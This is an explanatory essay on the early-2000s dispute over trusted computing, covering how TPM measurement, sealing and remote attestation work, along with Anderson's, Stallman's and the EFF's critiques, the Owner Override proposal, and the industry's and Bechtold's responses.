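# The dispute over trusted computing: the critiques by Ross Anderson, Richard Stallman and the EFF, and the industry's replies

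## What trusted computing was designed to do

Trusted computing is a set of hardware and software techniques that let a computer record what software it runs, tie encryption keys to that record, and prove the record's accuracy to someone over a network. Computer companies began developing an industry standard for it in 1999, chiefly to defend against viruses and intruders. The dispute that followed was about whether a computer's owner or a seller should control what it does when the two disagree. For example, a film company may want its customers to use a player that blocks copying, even if they would prefer one that allows it. On an ordinary PC the customer usually gets their way, because the film company cannot reliably find out which player is running.

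Trusted computing could supply that means, and three people became its best-known critics. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, argued that it would help sellers control copying and lock in customers. Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement, objected that it would take control of computers away from their owners. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, saw value in much of the design and proposed changing one part of it.

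### The consortium's chip and Microsoft's operating system

In October 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA). They said they were concerned about online commerce, because companies running networks of PCs had no standard hardware on which to base security. In its founding press release, the TCPA (1999) promised computer owners "complete control over information contained by the system". Taken literally, this covers purchased films as well as private diaries, and the later dispute was largely about purchased media.

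The first full specification was out by January 2001. That month, Redmond Channel Partner's *IBM Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform* (2001) reported that IBM had already put encryption chips into its NetVista desktops. In April 2003 a new body, the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), took over the specifications and extended the work to handheld computers, phones and servers. Fisher's *Trusted Computing Group Forms* (2003) reported that most of the old alliance's 200 members learned of the change from a mass e-mail the same morning. Both bodies specified a chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

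Microsoft was a founder of the alliance but had a separate project. It announced the project in July 2002 under the code name Palladium (Microsoft, 2002) and renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB) in January 2003. eWeek's *Microsofts Latest Security Plan* quoted Mario Juarez, a Microsoft product manager, as saying that the project "was not born out of the TCPA work".

The two differed a good deal in scale. The consortium was specifying a cheap component that any operating system could use. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) puts the target at a dollar or less added to the cost of a PC. Microsoft was planning a protected part of Windows, which needed a security chip and changes to the processor, the chipset, and the USB input and graphics hardware. The nexus, a small second kernel (the core of an operating system), would run on this hardware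 alongside ordinary Windows. Programs that needed protection would run under the nexus, and everything else would run as before.

Critics often treated the chip and the Windows project as one thing, which annoyed the chip's defenders. David Safford, a researcher at IBM, insisted that they were separate and that he was defending only the chip. In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002), he noted that nobody yet knew whether Palladium would support the TCPA chip. That was a fair point in October 2002, but by July 2003 Microsoft expected the next version of the TPM, 1.2, to serve as the security chip in its own design. In his October 2003 essay *Trusted Computing*, Schoen referred to the projects separately but argued that they were converging. He wrote that his criticism of attestation applied to both.

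### Four features, two of them in the chip

Microsoft (2003), in a technical FAQ on NGSCB, divided the new capabilities into four groups. Schoen's names for them are the plainer ones.

- **Memory curtaining** walls off part of the computer's main memory, so that one program cannot read or alter another's data. Even the operating system has no access to a curtained area.
- **Secure input and output** protects the path from the keyboard to a program and from the program to the screen, which defeats software that logs keystrokes or captures the display.
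- **Sealed storage** encrypts data so that only chosen software, on the same machine, can decrypt it.
- **Remote attestation** gives another computer a signed statement of what software this one is running.

LaMacchia, a software architect at Microsoft, wrote on a slide that the goal was to "protect software from software", including from malicious software that had gained the operating system's privileges. Schoen gives the example of a private diary. Sealing keeps the diary unreadable if a virus mails it to strangers, curtaining stops the virus from copying the text from memory while the diary is open, and secure input and output hides what the owner types.

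The TPM supplied sealed storage and the basis for remote attestation. Curtaining required changes to the processor and memory controller, and secure input and output required changes to the devices themselves. A PC with only a TPM could therefore seal files and attest to its software, but it could not hide one running program from another. The TPM records code as it was when the machine loaded it, so an attestation may not reveal an intruder who exploits a bug in a program already running.

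### How the machine measures its own start

Sealing and attestation in the TPM both depend on hashing. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. The early chips used SHA-1, which produces a 160-bit hash. Any change to the file gives, for practical purposes, a different hash. In trusted computing, a measurement is the hash of a piece of software, recorded in the TPM as the machine starts.

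The chip keeps measurements in special registers, at least sixteen of them, which go back to zero when the machine powers up. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only send the chip a measurement, and the chip then updates the register by a fixed rule:

new register value = hash(old register value joined to the measurement)

Ryan (2009), in *Introduction to the TPM 1.2*, writes the same rule as p := SHA-1(p‖m), where p is the register, m is the measurement and ‖ means joining end to end. Because each new value depends on the previous one, a single register can represent a sequence of programs in the order they ran.

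Take a machine that starts in three stages. The firmware built into the computer runs first and starts a loader, and the loader starts the operating system's kernel. Let F, L and K be the hashes of these three pieces of software, and let K* be the hash of a different kernel that somebody has put in place of the original. Each piece of software measures the next one before handing control to it. (Real PCs spread the measurements over several registers; one is enough to show the principle.)

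| Stage | Register with the original kernel | Register with the replaced kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Power on | R0 = 0 | R0 = 0 |
| Firmware measured | R1 = hash(R0‖F) | R1 = hash(R0‖F) |
| Loader measured | R2 = hash(R1‖L) | R2 = hash(R1‖L) |
| Kernel measured | R3 = hash(R2‖K) | R3* = hash(R2‖K*) |

The two startups are identical until the last line. The new kernel cannot then return the register to R3. It can send the chip further measurements, but it would have to find a number x for which hash(R3*‖x) equals R3, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. Restarting the machine clears the register, but measurement then begins again from the firmware.

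An attacker might instead alter the loader so that it starts the new kernel but reports the hash of the old one. This fails too, because the firmware has already measured the altered loader, which makes the register's value wrong before the loader reports anything. Each stage is measured by the one before it, except the first code to run, which nothing measures. The whole scheme depends on trusting that code, so Osborn and Challener want it completely write-protected. An attacker who can rewrite it can send the chip the expected values for F, L and K whatever the machine is really running.

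### The sealed file and the signed report

Suppose the owner seals a file while the register holds R3. Software encrypts the file with an ordinary key and passes that key to the TPM. The TPM encrypts it together with the condition that the register must hold R3, using a key of its own that never leaves the chip unencrypted. To open the file later, software passes the sealed package back, and the chip compares the condition with the register's current value. If the original kernel is running, the values match and the chip releases the file's key. If the kernel has been replaced, the register holds R3* and the chip does not release the key. Another computer cannot open a copy of the sealed package because its TPM lacks the original chip's key. BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption product, works this way, so the disk will not decrypt if malicious software has changed the firmware or the loader.

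A legitimate security update to the kernel changes its hash, just as a virus does. Anyone who seals a file to an exact set of measurements therefore has to plan for updates or lose access to the file after the first one.

Attestation uses the same register for a different purpose. The outside party that requests it, such as a bank, is called the verifier. The bank sends the computer a random number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The TPM signs the register value together with this number, and software on the computer returns the signature, a log of the individual measurements, and certificates showing that the chip is genuine. The bank then applies the hash rule to each log entry in order and checks that the final result matches the value the chip signed.

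If the kernel has been replaced, an unedited log lists K*, which the bank does not recognise. If someone has edited the log to list K instead, the bank calculates R3 from it, but the signature covers R3*, and the mismatch reveals the edit. The log can therefore be stored on an ordinary disk without protection.

The bank also needs evidence that a real TPM made the signature, since anyone can write a program that imitates one. Each chip has a unique endorsement key, usually with a certificate from the manufacturer. The chip does not sign reports with this key, because others could then use it to track its owner across the internet. Instead, it creates separate identity keys, and a trusted third party certifies that each belongs to a genuine TPM without telling the verifier which one. Ryan points out that the owner loses this anonymity if the third party and the verifier collude. A later method,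 Direct Anonymous Attestation, uses cryptographic proofs so that anonymity no longer depends on the third party.

These arrangements took time to put into practice. Safford wrote in 2002 that IBM had never recorded its chips' endorsement keys, because no customer had asked for it, so outsiders could not yet verify that the chips were genuine.

### A recorder without a veto

The replaced kernel in the boot example could still run. Some early criticism got this wrong. Anderson's widely read FAQ described a chip that takes charge when the PC starts, checks each component and executes it. Safford replied that the chip "does not and cannot control execution" and that it accepts requests and returns answers. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007) supports Safford. It states that measuring neither detects an unsafe configuration nor stops the machine from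 starting, and it leaves any such decision to other software, such as the operating system. Secure Boot, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 8, is a different mechanism in which the firmware checks a signature on the loader before executing it.

The record also doesn't show whether the software is good or bad. K identifies one exact kernel, and K* identifies another, which might be a virus, a security fix or something the owner wrote. In an interview that Microsoft (2003) published, the company's Bryan Willman compared attestation to a notary, who confirms who signed a document but not whether the document is any good. Schoen, who argued the other side, described the hash in a similar way.

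Whoever receives the report (the verifier) judges it by comparing it with lists of known hashes. The TCG expected hardware and software makers to publish these lists, but allowed anyone to do so. Safford was right that the specification contained no central list of approved programs, but a bank or a film seller could still keep its own list and reject every machine whose report did not match.

Owners could always switch the chip off, or leave it on and decline a particular request for attestation. On IBM's machines, according to Safford, they could disable it in the firmware settings, leave out its driver under Linux, or unplug the small board that carried it. Most buyers of version 1.2 machines never had to switch the chip off, because manufacturers shipped it turned off.

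However, no command makes the chip sign a false report. Identity keys sign only data that the TPM originated, so software cannot get a made-up register value signed. Owners may replace the endorsement key with one of their own, but a bank has no reason to accept a key that only the customer vouches for. Physical attacks were still possible. Safford said that the early chips were not built to withstand an owner with laboratory equipment, and Microsoft disclaimed protection against hardware attacks by whoever controlled the machine.

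The TCG stated openly that a computer may enter any state, including an insecure one, but may not "lie about states that it was or was not in". Schoen described the same rule for the owner, who can disable attestation entirely but cannot produce a false attestation. If she installs the kernel K* knowing exactly what it does, her machine holds R3*, just as it would if an intruder had installed it. She can send the bank a report of R3* or send no report. On a PC without attestation, she could also tell the bank's server that she was running K, and the server would have no way to check.

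## The argument that trusted computing serves sellers: copy control, lock-in and censorship

Ross Anderson first attacked trusted computing as a threat to competition. On 20 June 2002 he presented a paper on it at a conference in Toulouse on the economics of open source software. Markoff reported in *Fears of Misuse of Encryption System Are Voiced* (2002) that Anderson called the industry's plan a smoke screen by established companies to protect their markets. Six days after the talk, Anderson posted *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* (2002). He expanded it in July and published his fullest version, *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), in August 2003.

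### From a locked program to a locked-in customer

Anderson's argument starts with a program that its user cannot alter. On an ordinary PC, a copying limit in a media player lasts only until somebody patches the player. He conceded that Microsoft could already impose such limits through an update, but trusted computing would make them hard to escape, because a patched player has a different hash and would not get the keys to new films.

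Anderson expected each protected program to get its rules from an online server run by the program's maker. In his example, Disney would send a film only to a player whose maker had agreed to Disney's conditions. The player might collect a dollar per viewing, or refuse to work in some countries. A record company might sell a CD for a third of the price and allow only three plays.

The same server could also decide which other programs may open a file. If Word encrypted documents under Microsoft's rules, a competing word processor could read them only with Microsoft's permission. Competitors had worked out Word's format by studying it, and European law protected their right to do so. But Anderson pointed out that this was only a right to try, and that competitors would have little chance of breaking good encryption without the key. He compared this with printers, whose makers had put chips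 in ink cartridges since 1996 so that the machines would reject refills. Most software companies could not afford special hardware to tie products together in this way, but with trusted computing every customer's PC would already contain it.

Anderson then applied a rule from software economics, that a software company is worth about as much as the total cost to its customers of switching to competitors. This is because a customer will pay more than a rival charges only until the extra payments exceed the cost of switching. If N customers each face a switching cost S, and competition keeps the rival's price near cost, the company can collect profits with a present value of about N × S. Anderson admitted that the theory has "ifs and buts". A product like Office already had most of its market, so N could not grow much and Microsoft had a reason to raise S.

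Anderson's example is a law firm that wants to move from Office to OpenOffice, a free alternative. In 2003 the firm had to install the software, train its staff and convert its files. If this cost $1,000 for each of 50 employees, an illustrative figure, the total would be $50,000. Anderson imagined the same firm five years later, holding protected documents from perhaps a thousand clients, each of whom must issue a signed certificate before the firm can move that client's files. If each certificate takes $200 of staff time to obtain, also an illustrative figure, the certificates add $200,000 and the total rises to $250,000. Microsoft could then charge the firm about five times as much extra before switching became the cheaper option.

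Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that every client agrees. If each client independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all thousand would agree is about 1 in 23,000. The firm would probably have to keep some copies of Office for good.

The weak point in the lock-in argument is the assumption that Word would seal files so that only Microsoft's software could open them. A TPM does not make Word do this. Microsoft would have to design Word that way, and its customers would have to put up with it. Anderson thought that competition authorities might prohibit blatant lock-in, but that subtler kinds would be much harder to regulate. He expected record companies to gain only a little (Mick Jagger would become "very slightly richer") and thought the main effect would be to strengthen incumbents and reduce the number of new entrants.

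### Deletion, free software and the off switch

Anderson argued that a system built to stop piracy could also be used for censorship. If someone extracted a protected song from a hacked machine and put it on the web, a compliant player might recognise the song by a hidden watermark, report it, and receive an instruction to delete it along with everything else that came through the same machine. Once such a system existed, he argued, courts and governments would want to use it. A judge could order a software company to delete a defamatory paper if its author refused to, and a dictator's police could erase everything a dissident had written on her computer.

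Microsoft denied in July 2003 that NGSCB had any mechanism for deleting or disabling files. AARG!Anonymous (2002), posting to a cryptography mailing list, had already objected in *responding to claims about TCPA* that Microsoft could build blacklists into its products without any special chip. Both points are correct, but they do not fully answer Anderson, who by 2003 was describing deletion by applications. On an ordinary PC, the owner can patch out a deletion routine. With trusted computing she could still do so, but the patched program would lose its keys and could no longer open her protected files. The deletion routine could not affect unprotected files opened in ordinary programs.

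Anderson's argument about free software concerned the General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone modify a program and requires those who distribute modified copies to share the source code. *Ross's TCPA paper* (Anderson, 2002), a mailing-list post, describes how a company might get round the license. Anderson had learned that Hewlett-Packard (HP) was preparing a version of Linux for the TCPA chip. HP could publish all the code and still charge for the signature and certificate that let the software use the chip's features. Anyone could modify the code, but the modified version would have no signature, and a new security evaluation would cost at least six figures. Volunteers who saw companies profit from their work like this might stop contributing.

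Anderson agreed that users could turn trusted computing off, but said that their protected files and programs would then stop working. He compared this to Microsoft Word, which many people used only because colleagues sent them Word documents. He wrote in the 2003 version that by 2008 the cost of turning trusted computing off might be "simply intolerable".

### Safford's rebuttal and Anderson's revisions

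In October 2002, David Safford of IBM answered the July version of *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions* (2002). He wrote in his own name and said he had checked his comments on a machine that had the chip and ran both Windows and Linux. He insisted that the chip controls nothing, and pointed out that neither the specification nor any product contained a list of approved hardware or of revoked serial numbers. On the GPL, he replied that TCPA did not certify code at all and that IBM was preparing to release its own Linux code for the chip under that licence.

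Safford called copy control "stupid", but he compared blaming the chip for it to banning encryption because terrorists might use it. He added that a chip meant for DRM would have to withstand attacks by its owner, which this one was not built to do. This is a strong point, since one person who extracts a film can give it to everybody. He thought the chip's obvious use was protecting the owner's keys from viruses.

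Schoen also regarded some of the fears in circulation as misconceptions. Anderson's own revisions suggest that he gave ground on several points.

| | Anderson, version 0.1 (June 2002) | Anderson, version 1.0 (July 2002) | Anderson, version 1.1 (August 2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip at startup | Takes charge and executes each component | Also checks lists of approved and revoked items | Passively stores a hash; Microsoft's nexus checks the lists |
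| Turning it off | Always possible | Possible, but the chip still looks for pirated operating systems | Possible unless an administrator prevents it, but the owner loses access to protected files |
| Effect on the GPL | "May" undermine it | "Will" undermine it | "Will" undermine it |
| Lock-in | A "less obvious" implication | The last of Microsoft's listed motives | Microsoft's most important benefit |

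In July 2002 Anderson had written that the American government could shut down Saddam Hussein's PCs by blacklisting their Windows licences, even with the chip switched off. A year later he had removed that claim. He presented other corrections as changes in the technology, writing that the "initial version" had supervised startup and the current one was passive. But the chip that Safford tested in 2002 was already passive. Anderson also still maintained that a PC whose configuration changed significantly would have to go online for recertification, although Microsoft had written a month earlier that NGSCB needed no online connection.

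The economic argument still held after these replies, and Anderson gave it more space in 2003. Safford had shown that the chip did not enforce anyone's rules, but software companies might still use it to enforce theirs. A weaker form of the GPL argument also holds, since a verifier's own list of approved software may leave out a modified Linux kernel.

### Stallman's test of obedience

Richard Stallman's essay *Can you trust your computer?* (2002) circulated in the same month as Safford's reply. Stallman argued that a computer should take its orders from its user. He renamed trusted computing "treacherous computing" because it would make a machine systematically disobey its user.

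Most of Stallman's examples are about documents. In one, a boss e-mails an order to do something risky. When it goes wrong a month later, the e-mail has disappeared, so the employee cannot show who made the decision. In another, an e-mail orders staff to shred audit papers, and an employee forwards it to a reporter, who cannot open it. Stallman also feared for free operating systems. He wrote that some versions of the plan would require a company to authorise each operating system, and that free ones "could not be installed". This was never true of the TPM, which cannot stop any operating system from starting.

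Stallman did not object to encryption. He contrasted trusted computing, which he called "treacherous computing", with GNU Privacy Guard (GPG), a free program for encrypting e-mail. Someone who decrypts a message with GPG gets ordinary text that they can copy, forward or encrypt again. Under treacherous computing, a program would display the text but keep control of it, so in Stallman's view the security features would not serve the user as GPG's do.

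Stallman and Anderson both expected that if only trusted machines could read the latest Word files, people deciding one by one would give in. Anderson looked to competition law but had little hope that it would be enforced in time. Stallman wanted people to refuse together, and asked readers to tell Intel, IBM and HP that they did not want such machines.

Anderson and Stallman also differ in what would satisfy their objections. Anderson's objection is mostly economic, so vigorous competition between suppliers would remove much of the harm, though not the danger of censorship. Stallman's is moral. He held that people ought to be free to share what they have, so a locked player would wrong its user even if it were cheap and many companies sold one. He expected someone to break the copy restrictions, but said this was "no excuse for the system".

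The best reply to him came from AARG!Anonymous, who was answering John Gilmore, a co-founder of the EFF. In *responding to claims about TCPA*, Gilmore (2002) wanted a clear distinction between features that protect owners from others and features that protect others from owners. AARG!Anonymous doubted that anyone could make one. If the holder of a smart card cannot extract its key, the card both restricts and protects her. People benefit from being able to prove that they will keep a promise, and commerce depends on it. This justifies letting people bind themselves, but the argument is less persuasive where a dominant seller will deal with them on no other terms.

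### Was copy control the original purpose?

Anderson's evidence that trusted computing was meant for copy control came mainly from Intel. In a post of 24 June 2002, he repeated the reasoning he said the company had given him. Intel already had most of the market for PC processors, so it could grow only if people bought more PCs. The PC therefore had to become the centre of the home network, which would carry entertainment, and entertainment companies would insist on DRM.

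Stefek Zaba, who had worked for years within a few yards of the HP team working on the specification, replied two days later. Zaba (2002), in *Ross's TCPA paper [please submit]*, agreed that TCPA made DRM possible, along with secure key storage and protection against malicious software. But he denied that DRM was the driving force, and called the GPL scenario "far-fetched". He argued that customers could switch the features off, and that motherboard makers would drop a chip that added nothing buyers wanted, as most had done with HP's fast infrared port. Anderson (2002), in *Stefek Zaba's rebuttal*, answered that a senior Intel person had admitted the DRM aim to him in April, and that managers sometimes keep business plans from engineers.

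Gilmore also quoted a TCPA white paper in which a service provider checks that a subscriber's machine is trustworthy before supplying content. An early draft of the specification, since removed from the web, listed the delivery of "movies and songs" among the applications that might benefit. In July 2002 TCPA had answered "No" when asked whether its real goal was a DRM device, and Gilmore called that a lie. AARG!Anonymous replied that the white paper's wording was still on TCPA's site in another document, which suggests that TCPA was not trying to hide it. The same post cited a slide in which Intel's David Grawrock wrote that the five founders had "very different ideas" about what to include.

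These accounts are compatible. The documents show that the consortium had film and music delivery in mind early on, and Anderson's unnamed source suggests that this was the main attraction for some people at Intel. Zaba was describing what HP's engineers thought they were building. This evidence doesn't establish that DRM was the purpose of the whole alliance, so Anderson went too far in 2003 when he called it "the original motivation". Microsoft's position that year was similar to Zaba's. It said that NGSCB "is not DRM", but that companies could build DRM on it.

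### The hardware that came to enforce copy control

In a 2015 postscript to his essay, Stallman wrote that the TPM had been "a total failure" as a means of checking that PCs enforced DRM. He said its only current uses were innocent ones, such as detecting secret changes to a system, and he saw no immediate reason to leave it out of a computer. He reversed this view in a 2022 postscript, writing that the newer TPM2 "really does support remote attestation and can support DRM" and that the threat he had described in 2002 had become "terrifyingly real". However, his example of attestation in use was Google's check on Android phones, and he named no service that used a PC's TPM to protect films.

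The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Stallman founded, went further and claimed that most major streaming platforms used the TPM to decrypt video. Matthew Garrett, a developer who writes TPM software professionally, called this "just 100% wrong". Garrett (2025) explained in *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM* that a TPM is far too slow to decrypt high-definition video. It also cannot communicate with the graphics processor (GPU), so it would have to return the decrypted video to the operating system, where the user could copy it.

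On PCs the GPU does this work instead. The streaming service and the GPU negotiate keys that the operating system cannot read. The decoded film stays in memory that is also closed to the operating system, and the GPU adds it to the picture on its way to the screen, so a screenshot shows a black rectangle in its place. These are the two features known in the 2003 debate as memory curtaining and secure output, which the TPM never supplied. Garrett added, in posts under the name mjg59, that services could in principle use TPM attestation to check a PC's software before sending a film, but do not.

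Ultra HD Blu-ray discs relied on a different part of the PC, Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which let a program keep data in memory that even the operating system cannot read. According to CyberLink, which makes the PowerDVD player, a software player needed hardware-enforced protection to get a licence for these discs, and SGX was the only kind available. This came close to Anderson's Disney example, because the rights holders' licence terms determined both the player and the processor.

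Intel then dropped SGX from its consumer chips, and it confirmed that Ultra HD Blu-ray discs will not play on PCs with 11th-generation or newer Core processors. gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (January 2022) reports that CyberLink had told customers that support for newer machines was "no longer feasible". CyberLink's *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* advises them to keep their older processors and to check each Windows or driver update before installing it. Anderson had warned that people might lose music they had bought if they stopped paying for upgrades, whereas these customers could lose access to their films by upgrading.

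Streaming DRM still uses the GPU. Microsoft's DRM system, PlayReady, has a hardware tier called Security Level 3000, designed to satisfy producers of "premium Hollywood content", according to Microsoft's *Product Overview*. This tier long worked only in Microsoft's browser, but DoveRunner, a DRM vendor, now lists support in Chrome on Windows 11 with suitable graphics drivers. Fora Soft, another vendor, wrote in November 2026 that 4K and high-dynamic-range video requires this tier. PlayReady releases the key only to a device whose certificate proves that it is genuine and secure enough, much like what critics expected the TPM to do. PlayReady works just as well on a PC without a TPM, and Garrett complained that GPU makers had quietly deployed it while the FSF was campaigning against the TPM.

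## Remote attestation and the proposal to let owners override it

In his October 2003 essay *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk*, Schoen accepted that memory curtaining, secure input and output, and sealed storage offer real protection against viruses and intruders. He objected to remote attestation because it may require an owner to report changes she has made to her own software to someone who wants to prevent them.

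### Why it helps that nobody can check

A company can penalise an owner for her choice of software only if it can check what she is running. In 2003 some banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer. Customers who preferred another browser set it to identify itself as Internet Explorer, and the banks let them in. When Microsoft's MSN site briefly turned away rival browsers, people got round the block in the same way. If banks could demand attestation, these customers would have to use Internet Explorer or do without online banking. Schoen suggested that some companies would insist on a particular browser to make sure that people saw the advertisements, rather than for security.

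In *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, Schoen (2003) compared this uncertainty to the secret ballot, borrowing a point from the economist Thomas Schelling. Voters who cannot prove how they voted are hard to bribe or threaten, because nobody can check whether they complied. PC owners who cannot prove what they run are safe from pressure for the same reason, so giving them a way to prove it can leave them worse off.

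Schoen's main example of harm to competition was Samba, a free program that shares files with Windows machines. Its developers studied Microsoft's network protocol and wrote their own version without Microsoft's help. If Windows servers required attestation, Samba could not connect to them even if it imitated the protocol perfectly, because its hash would not match.

This could happen without anyone intending it. Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, pointed out that somebody has to examine each program before a verifier can decide to accept it, which might cost millions of dollars. Verifiers would naturally start with the most popular software and might never examine the rest, which would then become even less popular. Samba's developers had always done the work of making it compatible themselves, and they had good reason to. With attestation,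 the people running Windows servers would also have to do some of the work, although they had little to gain. This adds to Anderson's lock-in argument, which mostly concerned companies that set out to make switching expensive.

Schoen also called attestation the "linchpin" of DRM. Curtaining and sealing can protect a film only after a restrictive player has received it, and without attestation the seller cannot verify that it is sending the film to such a player.

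Developers of trusted computing replied that attestation was voluntary. Schoen answered that people would be under enormous pressure to agree to it if they needed it to reach their bank or their files. Someone who used an unusual operating system could lose services she already had because most other customers had agreed to attestation. Critics call attestation "coerced" when it is formally voluntary but required to get a service.

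A pseudonymous blogger, in Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), objected that this compared the wrong things. Some services might exist only because attestation made them safe to offer, so customers would lose nothing. That is plausible for new film services, but online banking and Samba already worked without attestation.

### How Owner Override works

The proposal dates from October 2002, when EFF staff met people from TCPA and Intel. According to Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy*, the industry side asked how a redesign could make the technology mainly help users trust their own computers. Schoen suggested an "Owner Override". Unlike the later version, his first also let the owner read data that a program had sealed, whatever rules the program's maker had set. He wanted to require the owner's physical presence, but Princeton CITP's *Schoen*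 (2002) noted that other people often have physical access to a machine too.

By late 2003 Schoen had narrowed the override to attestation. His *Give TCPA an Owner Override* proposed letting an owner who was physically present make the TPM sign a report as if its registers held values of her choice. She would prove her presence by an action such as pressing a button, which the hardware can distinguish from a software command. This would keep out viruses and remote intruders. The override would also require the owner's credentials, to keep out other people at the keyboard. The owner of an office PC is the employer, so staff could not use the override to escape the company's rules.

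Suppose a bank accepts only one browser, whose hash is B, and an altered copy has the hash B*. The operating system computes the browser's hash before starting it.

| What happened to the browser | What the bank learns from an ordinary PC | With attestation | With attestation and Owner Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered it | Nothing it can check | B: the browser is unaltered | B: the browser is unaltered, or the owner is concealing a change |
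| A virus altered it | Nothing it can check | B*: somebody or something altered the browser | B*: something altered the browser, and the owner has not concealed it |
| The owner altered it | Nothing it can check | B*: the same report as for a virus | B if she uses the override, B* if she does not |

Without the override, a report of B means that the browser is unaltered, but with it, the report means only that the owner knows about any change. This is nearly as good for a bank that wants to protect its customers from thieves, but useless for one that wants to choose their browser for them.

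If the owner alters her browser and a virus then alters it again, an override that simply signs B would hide both changes. A similar proposal from the previous month, Kursawe and Stüble's *Improving End-user Security and Trustworthiness of TCG-Platforms* (2003), avoids this by having the chip replace one particular measurement, chosen by the owner, with another. The virus's change would produce a measurement she had not chosen, so the chip would report that measurement unchanged.

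The override also makes it harder to know whose machine is reporting. David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had distinguished between attestation that convinces a computer's owner and attestation that convinces third parties. Wagner (2003), in *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card*, wrote that only the second kind created the danger of DRM and lock-in, and that Schoen's override basically turned it into the first. An administrator could still check her own servers. Schoen (2003), replying under the same title, described an attack that had begun to worry him.

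In this attack, a criminal replaces the customer's browser, B, with a version, B*, that connects to the criminal's computer instead of the bank's. When the bank asks for an attestation, the customer's chip signs an accurate report of B*, which the criminal discards. He then uses the override on his own PC, which also has a TPM, to produce a report of B. The bank sees a valid signature from a genuine chip and gives him the session keys. Without the override, his chip could only have reported his attack software.

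To prevent this, the bank has to know in advance which chip belongs to the customer. She could register its key at a branch, for example. An employer already knows which chip is in each of its PCs, but a bank with millions of customers would have a lot of extra work. Schoen thought this work might be worth it for chips that nobody could turn against their owners. Even so, it's a bigger change than his October essay suggested when it said the override would not undermine any benefit claimed for the TCG's design.

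Schoen had acknowledged other drawbacks of the override. Game companies could not use attestation to stop cheating, because a player could override it and run a modified game. Projects such as SETI@home, which send calculations to volunteers' PCs, could not rely on it to keep out people who return false results. The override would also make it hard to enforce rules that protect owners from their own mistakes. He argued that ordinary PCs could not do these things either, so the override would not take anything away.

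Criminals can also deceive owners into using the override. LWN's *The EFF's report on trusted computing* doubted that ordinary users would learn to use it safely. A fraudster who had infected a woman's PC might phone her, pretend to be from her bank and talk her through the override. Schoen conceded that no design could give owners total control and also stop them from being deceived this way.

Unlimited Freedom argued that the override would make attestation so useless that EFF might as well have asked for its removal. This is true when the verifier is dealing with strangers, since a report from an unknown chip would prove very little. But attestation would still be useful to an employer, or to a bank that has registered its customers' chips.

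### Bechtold's objections and a legal alternative

Stefan Bechtold gave the proposal its most careful criticism in *Owner Override*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. First, he doubted that the override would prevent lock-in. A messaging company could give its official program a secret, have the program seal it, and serve only programs that know it. The override changes what the chip signs, but not the register values that the chip checks before unsealing data. A rival's program would still have the wrong hash and could not unseal the secret.

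However, the company first has to deliver the secret, and the override does help at that point. The messaging company needs attestation to know which program is receiving the secret, just as a film seller needs it to know which player is receiving a film. With the override, the owner could present a rival program as the official one, and the rival program could keep the secret for later. Bechtold accepted that there might be ways round the seal but thought they could be too hard for the average user. A rival company could automate most of the work for its customers, though they would still have to press the button.

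The objection is stronger for files. If a word processor creates its own key and seals it, no outside party supplies anything, so a false attestation would not free the owner's existing documents from that word processor. Unlimited Freedom similarly argued that sealed storage was the primary cause of lock-in and that EFF was wrong about which features to oppose. Schoen admitted in his essay that sealing could make lock-in worse, but his 2003 proposal did nothing about it. His 2002 version would have, because it let owners read sealed data.

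Bechtold also thought the override did too much. It would defeat DRM and every other service that has to treat its own users as possible attackers. Schoen did not dispute this, so they disagreed about whether it mattered. Bechtold was fairly critical of DRM but did not want to rule it out. In *Owner Override and Distributed Computing* (2003), he added that shared computing projects also need to identify and exclude malicious participants.

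His legal objection was that the override might sometimes be unlawful. The American Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) and the European Copyright Directive restrict circumventing copy protection. An owner who sends a false report to get a film into an unapproved player might be breaking these laws, even though the override came with her computer. Modifying the hardware to get the same result would be no safer. A reader of Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* suggested that hobbyists would soon sell such modifications, as they had for game consoles, but another commenter replied that fear of the DMCA would discourage some of them.

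Bechtold instead proposed a legal rule under which verifiers would always receive true reports but could reject a program only for security reasons. AOL, for example, could not shut Yahoo's messaging program out of its network if that program was just as secure. Bechtold saw a precedent in the settlement of the American antitrust case against Microsoft, which allowed the company to withhold technical details of its security and DRM technology, but not simply to prevent competition.

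The rule would preserve DRM, distributed computing and protection against cheating, all of which the override gives up. But companies could easily disguise a wish to exclude competitors as a concern about security, as the court that approved the Microsoft settlement had noted. Bechtold admitted this and doubted that the United States would adopt such a rule soon. Somebody would also have to prove in each case that a rival program was equally secure, which is expensive for a project like Samba. With the override, Samba's users would not need anyone's permission. Bechtold did not choose between the two approaches.

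Kursawe and Stüble proposed a compromise in which the chip sends the substituted measurements along with the true ones, which it encrypts with a key belonging to the chip's manufacturer. The bank cannot read the true measurements when the customer logs in. If she later sues over a loss, the manufacturer can decrypt them to show whether she was using the bank's own software. She can choose her program but may have to bear any losses it causes. Bechtold (2004), in *Owner Override III*, found this interesting but pointed out that some companies need to know what software a customer is using before they provide a service. A film seller gains little from learning months later that a customer used a player that makes copies.

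### The companies' objection and EFF's other designs

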